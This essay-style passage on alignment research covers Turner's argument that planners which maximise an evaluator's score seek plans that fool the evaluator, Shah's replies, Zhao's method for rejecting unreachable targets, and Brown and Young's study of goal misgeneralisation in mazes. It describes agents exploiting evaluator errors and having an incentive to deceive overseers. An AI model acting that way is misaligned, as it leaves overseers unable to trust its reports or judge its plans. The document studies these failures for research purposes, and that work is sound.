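Many planners propose plans and keep the one that an evaluator scores highest. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that nobody should build a powerful agent this way. Suppose people want an agent to make diamonds, and the evaluator predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. The agent then aims for a high prediction rather than for actual diamonds. If some plan would cause the evaluator to predict an absurdly high number, the agent has an incentive to find it. Turner is about 95% confident that developers will not train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the planner.

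The danger grows with the number of plans. Suppose one plan in a million fools the evaluator completely and the planner draws its plans at random:

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one fools the evaluator |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

This seems to favour a tight limit on search, though Shah points out that comparing only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe by itself, because the plans aren't drawn at random. A network that has learned to propose high-scoring plans could include a misleading one in its first three.

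Turner would rather have agents that care about diamonds directly. He compares a child who wants to work hard with one who wants his mother to believe that he works hard. Only the second child has a reason to deceive her. Turner objects to agents that aim at a high evaluation, but not to people using evaluations as rewards in training. His objection covers agents that always choose the action an overseer would rate highest, if an action can be as elaborate as three paragraphs of text. He expects the problem to be manageable with a small set of simple actions.

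Shah replied that the alternative has a similar weakness. The mother might instil something slightly different, such as a love of difficult work, and the child would then keep taking harder courses and getting worse grades. If people mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and reward an agent for them, it may learn to value pictures. A capable agent will act on people's mistakes whether they affect how plans are scored or what the agent learns to value.

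Turner's defenders answered that his design only requires the agent to acquire the right value, while the other design also requires an evaluator that nobody can fool. Shah thought that both difficulties arise because people can't accurately judge the plans a capable system produces. Without solving that problem, they couldn't reliably instil the right values either. One defender eventually agreed that it wasn't obvious which design was better, though he still leaned towards Turner's.

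They also agreed that people can judge a plan without predicting all its consequences if they can see why the system chose it. A planner whose steps people can read offers this advantage, provided those steps are the true reasons for the choice.

### Targets that the agent can't reach

Planners can accept false plans even when nothing is trying to deceive them. Zhao studied this in Skipper and other agents that generate their own checkpoints, or targets. The test game is a grid with lava, a monster, a sword and a shield. The agent must collect the sword and shield before it meets the monster, and it can't put either down.

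The network that generates targets makes two kinds of error. About 3% of its targets are impossible, such as a grid with no agent in it. Another 5% are real situations that the agent can no longer reach, such as not having the sword after picking it up. If these errors were independent, a set of 12 checkpoints would contain at least one about 63% of the time. A false checkpoint can look like a shortcut to the monster, and the agent then pursues a target it can never reach.

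*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024), the paper behind this part of the thesis, notes that most planners that simulate the future, including MuZero, use every generated situation without question. Its remedy is an additional network that learns how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. After each step, the network updates its estimate:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

Here s is the situation before the step, s′ the situation after it, and g the target. D(s′, g) is zero if the agent has arrived, and infinite if the attempt has ended somewhere else. Suppose the agent in the corridor has the key, can't drop it, and aims for "in B without the key". No step brings it closer, so each update raises the estimate, and the planner learns to reject the target.

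The network can learn this only if it sees unreachable targets in training. Agents usually learn about targets from situations that occurred in the same attempt, and most of those are reachable. The researchers drew half of the training targets from the same attempt, a quarter from other attempts on the same grid, and a quarter from the generator, including its mistakes.

After training on 50 grids, with 20 runs of each version, Skipper pursued unreachable targets much less often and did better on new grids. LEAP also improved. It looks for the shortest chain of targets leading to the goal, so it tends to pick false targets that make the chain look short, and one such target ruins the whole plan. This is a small-scale example of Turner's problem, since the more strongly a planner selects for a good estimate, the more it selects for errors in that estimate. Failures were so common on the standard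 12×12 grid that Zhao tested LEAP on an 8×8 grid instead.

The remedy worked in simple games where Zhao could calculate exactly which situations were reachable. Skipper's generator had no incentive to get its targets past the check, so the remedy may be harder to apply to a planner that learns to do so. The check also tests only whether the agent can reach a target, so people would still have to judge whether the agent should pursue it.

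### Whether varied training fixes the goal

Varied training might improve an agent's skill without settling what it uses that skill for. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in mazes. Their agents had no separate planner and learned to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Every attempt used a new maze. Some agents then trained in a second stage with a different object. Each of the 108 resulting agents chose between two objects in 276 kinds of test maze.

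Although the mazes varied without limit, the agents didn't all learn the goal a person would describe. They tended to follow shape more than colour when faced with unfamiliar objects. Their choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and in 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

Goals from the first stage often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level V. In a simple version of the model, each feature of the object gains

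(V − v) × sᵢ² / (s₁² + s₂²)

where v is the object's value before training, sᵢ is how noticeable that feature is, and s₁ and s₂ are the same measure for its shape and colour. Suppose V is 5 and shapes are twice as noticeable as colours. An agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring:

| Feature | Value after the red cross | Value after the red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 4.0 | 4.0 |
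| Ring | 0 | 3.2 |
| Red | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The agent now reaches red rings reliably, so it would pass any test on its latest task. But when choosing between a black cross and a black ring, it goes to the cross about 69% of the time, because nothing in the second stage lowered the value it places on crosses. The ring also gained less value than it would have on its own, because red already had some.

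In the full model, training on one feature can change the value of another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. Developers may therefore be able to forecast some unwanted goals from an agent's training history. The evidence comes from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single run per agent.

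The effect of varied training depends on which features vary. Adding a thousand mazes with red crosses doesn't establish whether an agent should seek crosses or red objects, because every red cross is both. Training would have to separate the two, for example by including black crosses that earn no reward. A modular planner avoids this ambiguity when someone states its goal directly, but a value function or policy learned from the same mazes could still favour crosses.
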